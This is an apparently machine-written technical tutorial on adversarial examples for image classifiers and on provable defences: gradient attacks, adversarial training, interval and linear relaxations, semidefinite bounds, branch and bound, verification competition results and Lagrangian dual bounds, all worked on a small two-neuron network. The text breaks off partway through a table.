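# Provable defences against adversarial examples: convex relaxations, Lagrangian duality and Lipschitz-constrained networks

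## Adversarial examples and what a certificate proves

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score. Neural networks do this very well on ordinary pictures, but for most trained networks, a short computation can find a change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, that makes the network predict a wrong class. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

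A provable defence is a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, at a given input, no change below a stated size can alter the prediction. The guarantee covers every such change, including ones no attacker has thought of yet. Researchers seek such proofs because of how attacks work and what happened to defences that they had only tested.

### Finding adversarial examples

Gradient attacks came out of computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) attacked detectors that spot malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to break the file, while adding content is easy, so the attack only raised the counts. It followed the gradient of the detector's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest, up to a limit on the number of added keywords. Against a linear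 detector, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection.

Neural networks looked much safer in the same test because their score was nearly flat around most malicious files, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped where it began. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, and the neural networks became far easier to evade. The networks had seemed robust only because the first attack was poorly suited to them.

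Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51% even though the digits were hardly readable. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

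Why should such small changes matter so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that plain linear arithmetic is enough. Take a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size w. Move every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score, and the score rises by εwn. Each move is tiny, but an image has thousands of inputs. The argument led to a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

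x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

L is the loss, which training minimises and which is large when the network gives the true class y a low score. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version of this step the standard attack. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts at a random point near x and takes many small steps of size α:

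xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π moves the point back inside the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), the maximum running over all permitted δ

where θ stands for the network's weights. In practice each training step attacks the current network and then updates the weights on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with their one-step attack and cut the error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger radii a network can overfit to one-step examples and have no resistance at all to PGD. So they trained against PGD itself.

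Their results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, show that accuracy measured under attack depends on the attacker's effort. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the same network classified 56.1% correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

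Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods had found close to the highest loss, and so that a better attack would not push the figure much lower. They conceded that the result does not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack only approximates the inner maximum, and reducing this bound does not guarantee a lower worst-case loss.

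### Defences that later attacks broke

Many other defences appeared in those years, but most did not last. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven had good results because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless, as in the PDF example, though this time often by design.

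The attack needed only simple repairs. If a defence first passes the image through a cleaning step that has no usable gradient, the attacker can run that step normally in the forward direction and treat it as the identity when computing gradients, because its output resembles its input. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. Mądry's adversarial training, which was also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

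Defences kept failing even as testing improved. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, which uses attacks designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of them tested this way, and circumvented every one using known techniques. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents a break that took two and a half hours from first opening the code, which was a typical time.

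The pattern continues in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which covers attacks on images of web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, one of the defences it covers, accuracy under attack was 40.0% when the attacker was unaware of the compression and 8.3% when the attack allowed for it. Tramèr and colleagues had insisted that adaptive attacks need tuning by hand and cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) made that an open question by testing whether language models can break published image defences on their own.

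Adversarial training has held up, so tested defences don't always fail, but nobody could tell from the original tests which ones would. As Athalye and colleagues pointed out, one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while defending it means showing that no attack can succeed. No number of failed attacks can show this, but a proof can, because it covers every permitted change at once. Their study left out two defences accepted at the same conference that came with provable security claims.

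### Margins, certificates and verifiers

Such a proof concerns the perturbation ball around an input x, which is the set of all inputs within a radius ε of x. Distance is measured in either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the ball is a box. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the ball is round.

The margin m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the prediction is correct when the margin is positive. The worst-case margin is the smallest value of m in the ball. If it is positive, the network is robust at x.

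A certificate is a computed proof that the prediction stays constant over the ball. It is usually a provable lower bound on the worst-case margin, so if the bound is positive, the worst-case margin is too. An attack gives an upper bound, because any point it finds in the ball has a margin at least as large as the worst one. The certified radius of a method at x is the largest ε for which the method certifies the prediction.

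The program that looks for such a proof is a verifier, and it can have two virtues. It is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if it also settles every case, given enough time, so that it produces an actual adversarial example whenever it cannot produce a proof. Soundness is not negotiable, because an unsound certificate proves nothing. Completeness is, and most verifiers for large networks do without it. When an incomplete verifier fails on an input, the input may be vulnerable, or the bound may just have been too loose. (Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, relaxes the guarantee in another way: it holds only with high probability.)

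### Three accuracies and their order

These notions give three percentages over a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust at radius ε. The quantity of interest is true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball, which lies between certified and empirical robust accuracy.

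The order follows from the definitions. If a sound verifier certifies a correctly classified input, the input really is robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy. If an input really is robust, no attack inside the ball can succeed on it, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed the empirical figure. And an attacker may always choose to change nothing, so the empirical figure cannot exceed clean accuracy:

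certified ≤ true robust ≤ empirical robust ≤ clean

Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, 60 of those remain correctly classified under every attack tried, and the verifier certifies 40. The true robust accuracy is then between 40% and 60%. The 20 images that withstand the attacks but are not certified remain undecided, and a better attack or a tighter verifier could settle them. The two figures bound the same quantity only if they are for the same network and the same perturbation ball.

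A certificate proves only that the network's prediction does not change near x, so a wrong prediction can be certified too. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly.

### The standard test settings

Most published comparisons use CIFAR-10. Its images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which papers scale to lie between 0 and 1. Papers give radii in 255ths because ordinary image files store each value in 8 bits, which makes 1/255 the smallest possible step on this scale. The usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255 for the ℓ∞ norm, and 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 for the ℓ2 norm.

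The usual ℓ2 radii are not larger than the ℓ∞ radii in any useful sense, although the numbers are bigger. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 may change all 3,072 values by that amount at once. The Euclidean length of that change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, while the largest of the usual ℓ2 radii is about 0.42.

| Setting | Largest change to one value | Longest Euclidean distance from x |
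|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 36/255 | 0.14 |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 72/255 | 0.28 |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | 108/255 | 0.42 |

No ball in the table contains a ball of the other norm. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on one pixel, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids, and an ℓ∞ attacker can reach corners far outside the ℓ2 ball. A certificate in one norm therefore implies only a much weaker one in the other. An ℓ2 certificate at 108/255 implies an ℓ∞ certificate at about 1.95/255, just short of the smaller standard setting. Covering the ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 443/255. Certified accuracies in the two norms measure robustness to different sets of perturbations, so 60% in one is neither better nor worse than 40% in the other.

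### A network small enough to solve by hand

A very small network makes it possible to compare verifiers on equal terms. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons, and its margin is

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU(z), the rectified linear unit, is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take x = (0, 0) and an ℓ∞ radius of 1, so that each input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. At the centre the margin is 2.5. What is the worst-case margin over the box?

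Each ReLU is either on or off, which leaves four cases.

- If both are on, they sum to (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If only the first is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂, again at most 2.
- If only the second is on, the sum is x₁ − x₂, also at most 2.
- If both are off, the sum is 0.

Together, the two terms subtract at most 2, and they subtract exactly 2 everywhere on the edge x₁ = 1. The worst-case margin is therefore 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the network is robust on this box. For a general radius ε, the worst-case margin is 2.5 − 2ε, so the network is robust at any radius below 1.25.

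A fast gradient sign attack that starts at the centre does not move, because both ReLUs are exactly at their kink there and deep-learning software conventionally sets the slope at the kink to 0. PGD with a random start does better, but in the triangle to the left of the centre, which is a quarter of the box, both ReLUs are off and the margin is flat. A run that starts in this triangle stays where it started, with a margin of 2.5. Almost every other start leads to the edge x₁ = 1 and the correct answer.

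The mistake is harmless for this network. But changing 2.5 to 1.5 makes the worst-case margin −0.5, so the network has adversarial examples, and one in four PGD runs still misses them. A few restarts fix this in two dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions nobody knows the size of the flat regions in advance, so we can't tell how many restarts are enough.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Checking the cases one by one is sound and complete, but there can be too many to check. Two ReLUs gave four cases, and n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in this method. It proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete, which puts this problem among the hardest whose solutions are easy to check. The search for an adversarial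 example in an ℓ∞ box is a problem of this kind.

The easy half of the proof is that anyone can check a proposed input by running the network on it. For the hard half they translated 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then a single ReLU computes a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

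y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The output for each clause is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The outputs for n clauses can add up to n only if some assignment satisfies the entire formula. A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Any program that could always decide quickly what such a network can output would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

So unless P = NP, no method can verify every ReLU network in time that grows polynomially with the network's size. This is the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' solver splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, which is often never. They used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which a full enumeration could mean 2³⁰⁰ cases. One property was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the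 other aircraft is far enough away. These networks were about ten times the size of any verified before, but still small next to an image classifier with many thousands of ReLUs.

For larger networks, verification methods usually give up completeness and compute a bound that is sound and quick to compute but somewhat too pessimistic. The small network shows how this pessimism arises. Its first ReLU reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1) and its second reaches 2 at (1, −1), but no single input brings both to 2. An exact method must account for this constraint, but a faster method may ignore it and therefore subtract more from the margin than any real input could.

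## Bounding a network's output with convex relaxations

Most verifiers for larger networks start with a quick lower bound on the worst-case margin. They often get it by minimising the margin over a set that is larger than the set of outputs the allowed perturbations can produce, but easier to search.

### Why a larger set still gives a proof

As the input x ranges over the perturbation ball, the values of x, the ReLU inputs z and the ReLU outputs y together trace out a set S. The worst-case margin is the smallest margin on S. The ReLUs make S non-convex, so minimising over it is hard in general.

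A convex relaxation is a larger set R that contains all of S and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of R stays inside R. Enlarging a set can only lower the minimum over it:

smallest margin on R ≤ smallest margin on S

If the left side is positive, the right side is too, which proves robustness. A negative left side is inconclusive, because the lowest point of R may be one that no real input produces.

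The left side can be computed because the problem is convex. The margin over any one rival class is a linear function of the last hidden layer, and every local minimum of a linear function on a convex set is global. A descent solver therefore reaches the global minimum, whereas PGD on the original network may stop at a local minimum that isn't global. The verifier solves one such problem for each rival class and takes the lowest result.

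### Interval bounds

The crudest useful relaxation is a box. Interval bound propagation, or IBP, pushes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe the result as a box in output space that contains everything the network can produce over the ball. Suppose the inputs to a linear layer z = Wx + b lie within a distance r of a centre μ, with a separate r for each input. Then

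centre of z = Wμ + b

radius of z = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. Each entry of z is a weighted sum, and it moves furthest when every input goes to whichever end of its interval pushes the sum the same way. That is why only the sizes of the weights matter for the radius. The ReLU is easier still. It never decreases, so it turns the interval from l to u into the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

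In the running example, the centre is (0, 0) and both radii are 1. The rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each ReLU has an input between −2 and 2 and an output between 0 and 2. Together they subtract at most 4, so the proved margin is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The true worst-case margin is 0.5, so the method fails to certify a robust input.

The error comes in at the last step, which adds two maxima that no single input reaches together.

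This kind of error compounds in a deep network. For example, a linear layer that sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂)/√2 preserves all distances, and applying it twice gives back the original point. But the interval rule multiplies the radius by √2 each time, so after ten such layers the box is 32 times too wide in each direction, even though the ten layers together leave every point unchanged. For this reason, interval bounds are usually useless for networks trained in the ordinary way. Computing them takes only about as much work as running the network twice, though, and they are far tighter on networks trained to suit them (discussed in the section on certified training).

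### The triangle around a ReLU

IBP keeps the range of z and the range of y but drops the connection between them. A better relaxation keeps some of it. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on over the ball and y = z exactly. If u is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above it, needs any relaxing. Its graph is a bent line from (l, 0) through the origin to (u, u), and the smallest convex set around that line is a triangle:

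y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The third inequality bounds the output above by the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the relaxation allows any value up to −ul/(u − l). The relaxation therefore loses very little precision on a neuron that is only just unstable, with l or u close to 0.

Every constraint is now linear. The input lies in a box, each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and each unstable neuron adds three inequalities. Minimising the margin under these constraints is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The relaxation comes from work by Rüdiger Ehlers in 2017.

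For both neurons of the running example l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two copies gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

and the proved margin is −0.5. That is a full point better than the intervals, and still not a proof. The linear program reaches this value at x = (1, 0), for example, by setting both outputs to 1.5. The real outputs there are 1 and 1, and the real margin is 0.5.

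Defining each neuron's triangle requires its bounds l and u. The tightest bounds come from solving two more linear programs for each neuron, working from the first layer to the last. A practical network can have millions of neurons, so this is far too slow for routine use.

### Backward linear bounds

CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods from 2018 and 2019, get most of the benefit without a linear-programming solver. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, give a common derivation. Each unstable ReLU gets one straight line above it and one below, and the verifier works backwards from the margin to the input:

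1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output y by a line in z. For a lower bound on the margin, use the lower line where the weight on y is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. Substitute z = Wy + b, with y now standing for the previous layer's outputs, collect terms, and repeat until only the input x is left.

What remains is a single linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball, a · x + c. On an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀ its minimum is

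a · x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … )

In the running example both ReLUs carry a weight of −1, so both take the upper line z/2 + 1. The margin is then at least

2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x₁

which is at least −0.5 on the box, the same as the linear program. The input x₂ cancels during the substitution, something that interval arithmetic cannot achieve because it replaces each neuron by numbers straight away. On the ten distance-preserving layers, backward substitution multiplies the matrices together, gets the identity and makes no error.

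The upper line is always the top edge of the triangle. The triangle has two lower edges, but only one lower line is allowed, and any bound y ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. Earlier methods such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ gave the lower line the same slope as the upper line. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope separately for each neuron to keep the gap small. If z runs from −1 to 3, a slope of 1 leaves an area of 2 between the lines, while a slope of 0 leaves 6. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. Since every slope in the range is valid, the verifier can stop this search at any time and still have a sound certificate.

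The method also requires the bounds l and u for the hidden neurons, which it computes by running the same backward pass from each layer in turn. The computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. This is manageable, and most of the computation is matrix products, which run efficiently on a GPU.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Faster solvers and better slopes can bring these methods closer to the linear program with triangles. In 2019, when most fast verifiers were variations on the same idea, Salman and colleagues investigated whether the linear program itself was good enough.

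Salman and colleagues considered every relaxation that works layer by layer, replacing the graph of each activation function with a convex set over the range from l to u. The best choice is the smallest such set, which for a ReLU is the triangle. IBP, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly all belong to this class, so none of them can give a better bound than the program that uses the smallest set for every activation. They also proved that Lagrange multipliers, the subject of the next section, give the same bound as that program, whether applied to the relaxed problem or the original one. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other common activations.

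In the running example, the ranges from −2 to 2 are exact and the triangles are as small as possible, so no layer-by-layer relaxation can prove a lower bound above −0.5.

To measure how much the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the best program exactly, using a separate linear program for every bound on every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with a fast backward method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, with PGD, and with an exact solver limited to one hour per image. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies on MNIST for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways.

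| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy, from the exact solver | Certified by the best layer-wise relaxation | Certified by the fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 98.0% | 79.6% | 51.3% to 79.6% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.1 | 96.7% | 84.1% | 65.6% to 83.8% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| On the fast method's bounds | 0.1 | 95.9% | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

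For the adversarially trained network, the exact solver proved 65.6% of the test images robust within its time limit, while the best relaxation proved 38.4%. So at least 27 percentage points of the shortfall come from the relaxation rather than from real weaknesses in the network. Solving the relaxed program exactly instead of approximately recovered only about 10 points.

In a second test they searched for the largest radius each method could certify. On MNIST, the certified radii for ordinarily and adversarially trained networks were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, the factor was 1.5 to 2. This evidence is weaker because the test used only ten images from each dataset and PGD may have missed closer adversarial examples.

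The results are much more encouraging in the last row of the table, where the network was trained on relaxation bounds and even the fast method certifies within 4 points of the true value. The looseness therefore depends on the network as well as the method, and Salman and colleagues acknowledged that a suitable training procedure might make the barrier harmless.

### Constraints that link neurons

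The barrier applies to methods that relax each neuron using only its own range. In the running example, the ranges of z₁ and z₂ do not show that both depend on the same inputs.

One remedy is to relax a ReLU together with the linear layer in front of it, as Ross Anderson and colleagues did in 2018. The bounds on y may then depend on the layer's individual inputs and not only on their weighted sum z. For the first neuron, this allows the inequality

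ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂

It holds because x₁ is at most 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative on the box. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is its true minimum.

A multi-neuron relaxation can also include y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 directly, as a constraint on a group of neurons. Good constraints are hard to find, because a layer with 1,000 neurons has about half a million pairs, and each pair can have many valid inequalities, most of which don't affect the final bound.

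Semidefinite relaxation, which Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang applied to ReLU networks in 2018, links all the neurons at once. It starts from an exact description of the ReLU:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0

The equation makes y equal to either 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. These constraints are non-convex only because the equation multiplies unknowns together. The relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix with one row and one column for every input and neuron. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the unknowns, as computed from the matrix, cannot be negative. The resulting set is convex, and it contains every actual behaviour of the network because actual products always meet this condition.

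This relaxation proves the running example robust, though not with the exact margin. Write s for y₁ + y₂ and d for y₁ − y₂. Adding the equations for the two ReLUs and completing the squares gives

(s − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2

so s is at most x₁ + √2, and therefore at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The argument uses only squares and products of pairs, so it remains valid inside the relaxation, and the relaxation does allow s to reach this value. The proved margin is about 0.09.

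Neither the triangle relaxation nor the semidefinite relaxation is always tighter. Salman and colleagues note that the triangle can be tighter, for example when a layer has a single neuron. Semidefinite programs also take a lot of computation, since a network with 10,000 neurons needs a matrix with 100 million entries.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound applies the same fast relaxation to smaller problems. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The verifier first tries to prove the whole problem with a relaxation. If that fails, it runs the network on the possible adversarial example that the relaxation produced. If the example is real, the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem by whether that ReLU's input is negative or positive. The ReLU is linear in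 each part, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The verifier repeats the process on both parts, and the proof is complete once every part is proved.

On the running example, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, which it reaches at the input (1, 0). The network's true margin there is 0.5, so this input is not an adversarial example, and the verifier splits on the first neuron.

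- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is off. The second subtracts at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this part is finished.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x₁ + x₂. The second still needs its triangle, and at the corner (1, 1) the relaxed bound is again −0.5. The verifier has to split on the second neuron.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the two ReLUs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. The margin is at least 0.5.
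  - If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, only x₁ + x₂ remains, which is also at most 2. The margin is at least 0.5.

Three parts are enough, instead of all four cases, because the first part did not need a second split. The saving is trivial with two neurons, but in a larger network, settling one part early with the relaxation may spare the verifier from checking billions of cases individually.

The method is complete because, once it has fixed the sign of every unstable ReLU's input, the network is linear on the remaining part of the input region and a linear program gives the exact answer. Its worst-case running time is still exponential, and no complete method can run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

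The example's network has no constants inside its ReLUs, so every bound on their sum grows in proportion to the radius. This gives the range of radii that each method can certify:

| Method | Largest sum of the two ReLUs | Proved margin at radius 1 | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Triangle or backward linear bounds | 3 | −0.5 | 0.83 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 | 0.09 | 1.04 |
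| Linked constraints or branch and bound | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The verifier's choice of which neuron to split matters a great deal. Trying every candidate would be too slow, because each one requires solving two new problems. Fukuda and colleagues explain a common shortcut. When the verifier writes its bound in terms of Lagrange multipliers, the bound becomes a sum with separate terms for each neuron. A neuron's terms require no extra computation, and they give an estimate of how much splitting that neuron would help.

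### What current verifiers can settle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and the tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

The tool α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it settled 2,575 problems, and the runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437. α,β-CROWN starts with backward linear bounds and improves their slopes (the α part), then uses branch and bound with a backward pass that accounts for the splits (the β part). It also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints, such as y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 in the running example, that tighten the relaxation without removing any real behaviour. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed in *The 6th International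 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools seemed to be converging on linear bound propagation on GPUs combined with branch and bound.

This was still true a year later, on a larger set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second, settling 3,108 problems with no wrong answers.

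SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much can be solved without branching. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and leaves the problem unresolved if all three fail.

| Problems (2026) | Networks | Time limit per problem | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 | 92 of 186 |
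| CIFAR-100 images | 2 residual networks, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 | 158 of 200 | 33 of 200 |
| Hard cases from certified training | 6 convolutional networks | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 11 of 60 |
| Whole main track | up to 138 million parameters | varies | 3,164 of 3,373 | 3,108 of 3,373 | 1,551 of 3,373 |

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the collision-avoidance networks in 2017, when some properties took days to check. Three tools now settle each of these problems in under two minutes.

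SuperSimple solved 33 CIFAR-100 cases and 11 of the hard cases, all by finding counterexamples. It did not prove robustness in any case, while α,β-CROWN found 127 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 27 on the hard cases. The gap is smaller than these counts suggest, because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 set had removed every image that plain CROWN could certify, and SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

The 94% applies to problems that the proposing teams chose to be challenging but within reach, so it doesn't measure the chance of verifying an arbitrary network. Many of the problems involve small networks or only a few inputs. The CIFAR-100 networks are large, but they were trained using CROWN's bounds, which makes them much easier to certify than ordinary networks of that size. The competition's vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism of language models, have only about 70,000 parameters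 because their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible.

Even the best verifier cannot always decide whether a network trained for certification is robust on a given image. The hard cases in the table come from six such networks. Before the competition, the proposer of that set ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and about 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. For one CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, certified accuracy was 66.0% and 6.6% of the images remained undecided. A wider version had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but 14.3% of its images were undecided. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, so nobody yet knows which is more robust.

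## Certificates from Lagrange multipliers

Lagrange multipliers make verification easier by changing the objective function, whereas a convex relaxation enlarges the set of points to search. Each layer of a network is a list of equations relating its outputs to its inputs, and the ReLU equations make the search hard. A verifier can drop all these equations, let every neuron vary separately within its range, and add a penalty to the objective for each violated equation. The penalty is the violation times a multiplier. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound on the worst case, so the verifier only has to look for ones that make the bound tight.

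### Why any prices give a valid bound

Take the problem of finding the largest value of f(v) among points v that satisfy an equation g(v) = 0. Choose any number λ, forget the equation, and find the largest value of f(v) + λg(v) instead. Every point that satisfied the equation is still available, and at such a point the penalty is zero, so the new maximum cannot be lower than the old one:

largest f(v) with g(v) = 0 ≤ largest f(v) + λg(v) without the equation

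This inequality is called weak duality. A badly chosen λ may reward violations and give a very loose bound, but the bound still holds. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises the right-hand side.

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, put a price on every equation in a network. They looked for an upper bound on a rival class's score minus the correct class's score. If this bound is negative for every rival, the network is robust on the ball. Write x for the values entering a layer, z = Wx + b for the inputs to its activation functions, and y = h(z) for the outputs, which enter the next layer. With a price μ on each linear equation and λ on each activation, the verifier maximises

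rival score − correct score + Σ μ · (Wx + b − z) + Σ λ · (h(z) − y)

where the sums run over the layers. Every neuron must also stay within bounds that the verifier has computed beforehand, for instance with interval arithmetic. Real activations always satisfy these bounds, so they exclude nothing real. Without them the penalised objective could usually grow for ever.

### One small problem per neuron

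When multiplied out, the penalised objective is a sum of terms that each involve only one neuron or only the input image. Its maximum is the sum of the terms' maxima, so the verifier can maximise each term separately.

- A neuron's output y appears only in linear terms, so the maximum is at one end of its range.
- A neuron's input z appears only in λh(z) − μz. For a ReLU the maximum is at the lower bound, at zero or at the upper bound, so the verifier checks three numbers.
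- The image appears in a linear function, whose maximum over an ℓ∞ ball follows from the same formula as in backward linear bounds.

The running example needs an upper bound on y₁ + y₂, where each y is the ReLU of its z, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Set the price on both ReLU equations to 1, which makes the y terms cancel, and use the same price μ on both linear equations. What remains is

ReLU(z₁) − μz₁ + ReLU(z₂) − μz₂ + 2μx₁

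Each z can now be anything between −2 and 2, whatever x is. The expression ReLU(z) − μz equals 2 − 2μ at the upper end and 2μ at the lower end, and x₁ is at most 1. For any μ of at least 0, the bound is therefore

2 × max(2 − 2μ, 2μ) + 2μ

| Price μ | Bound on the sum of the two ReLUs | Proved margin |
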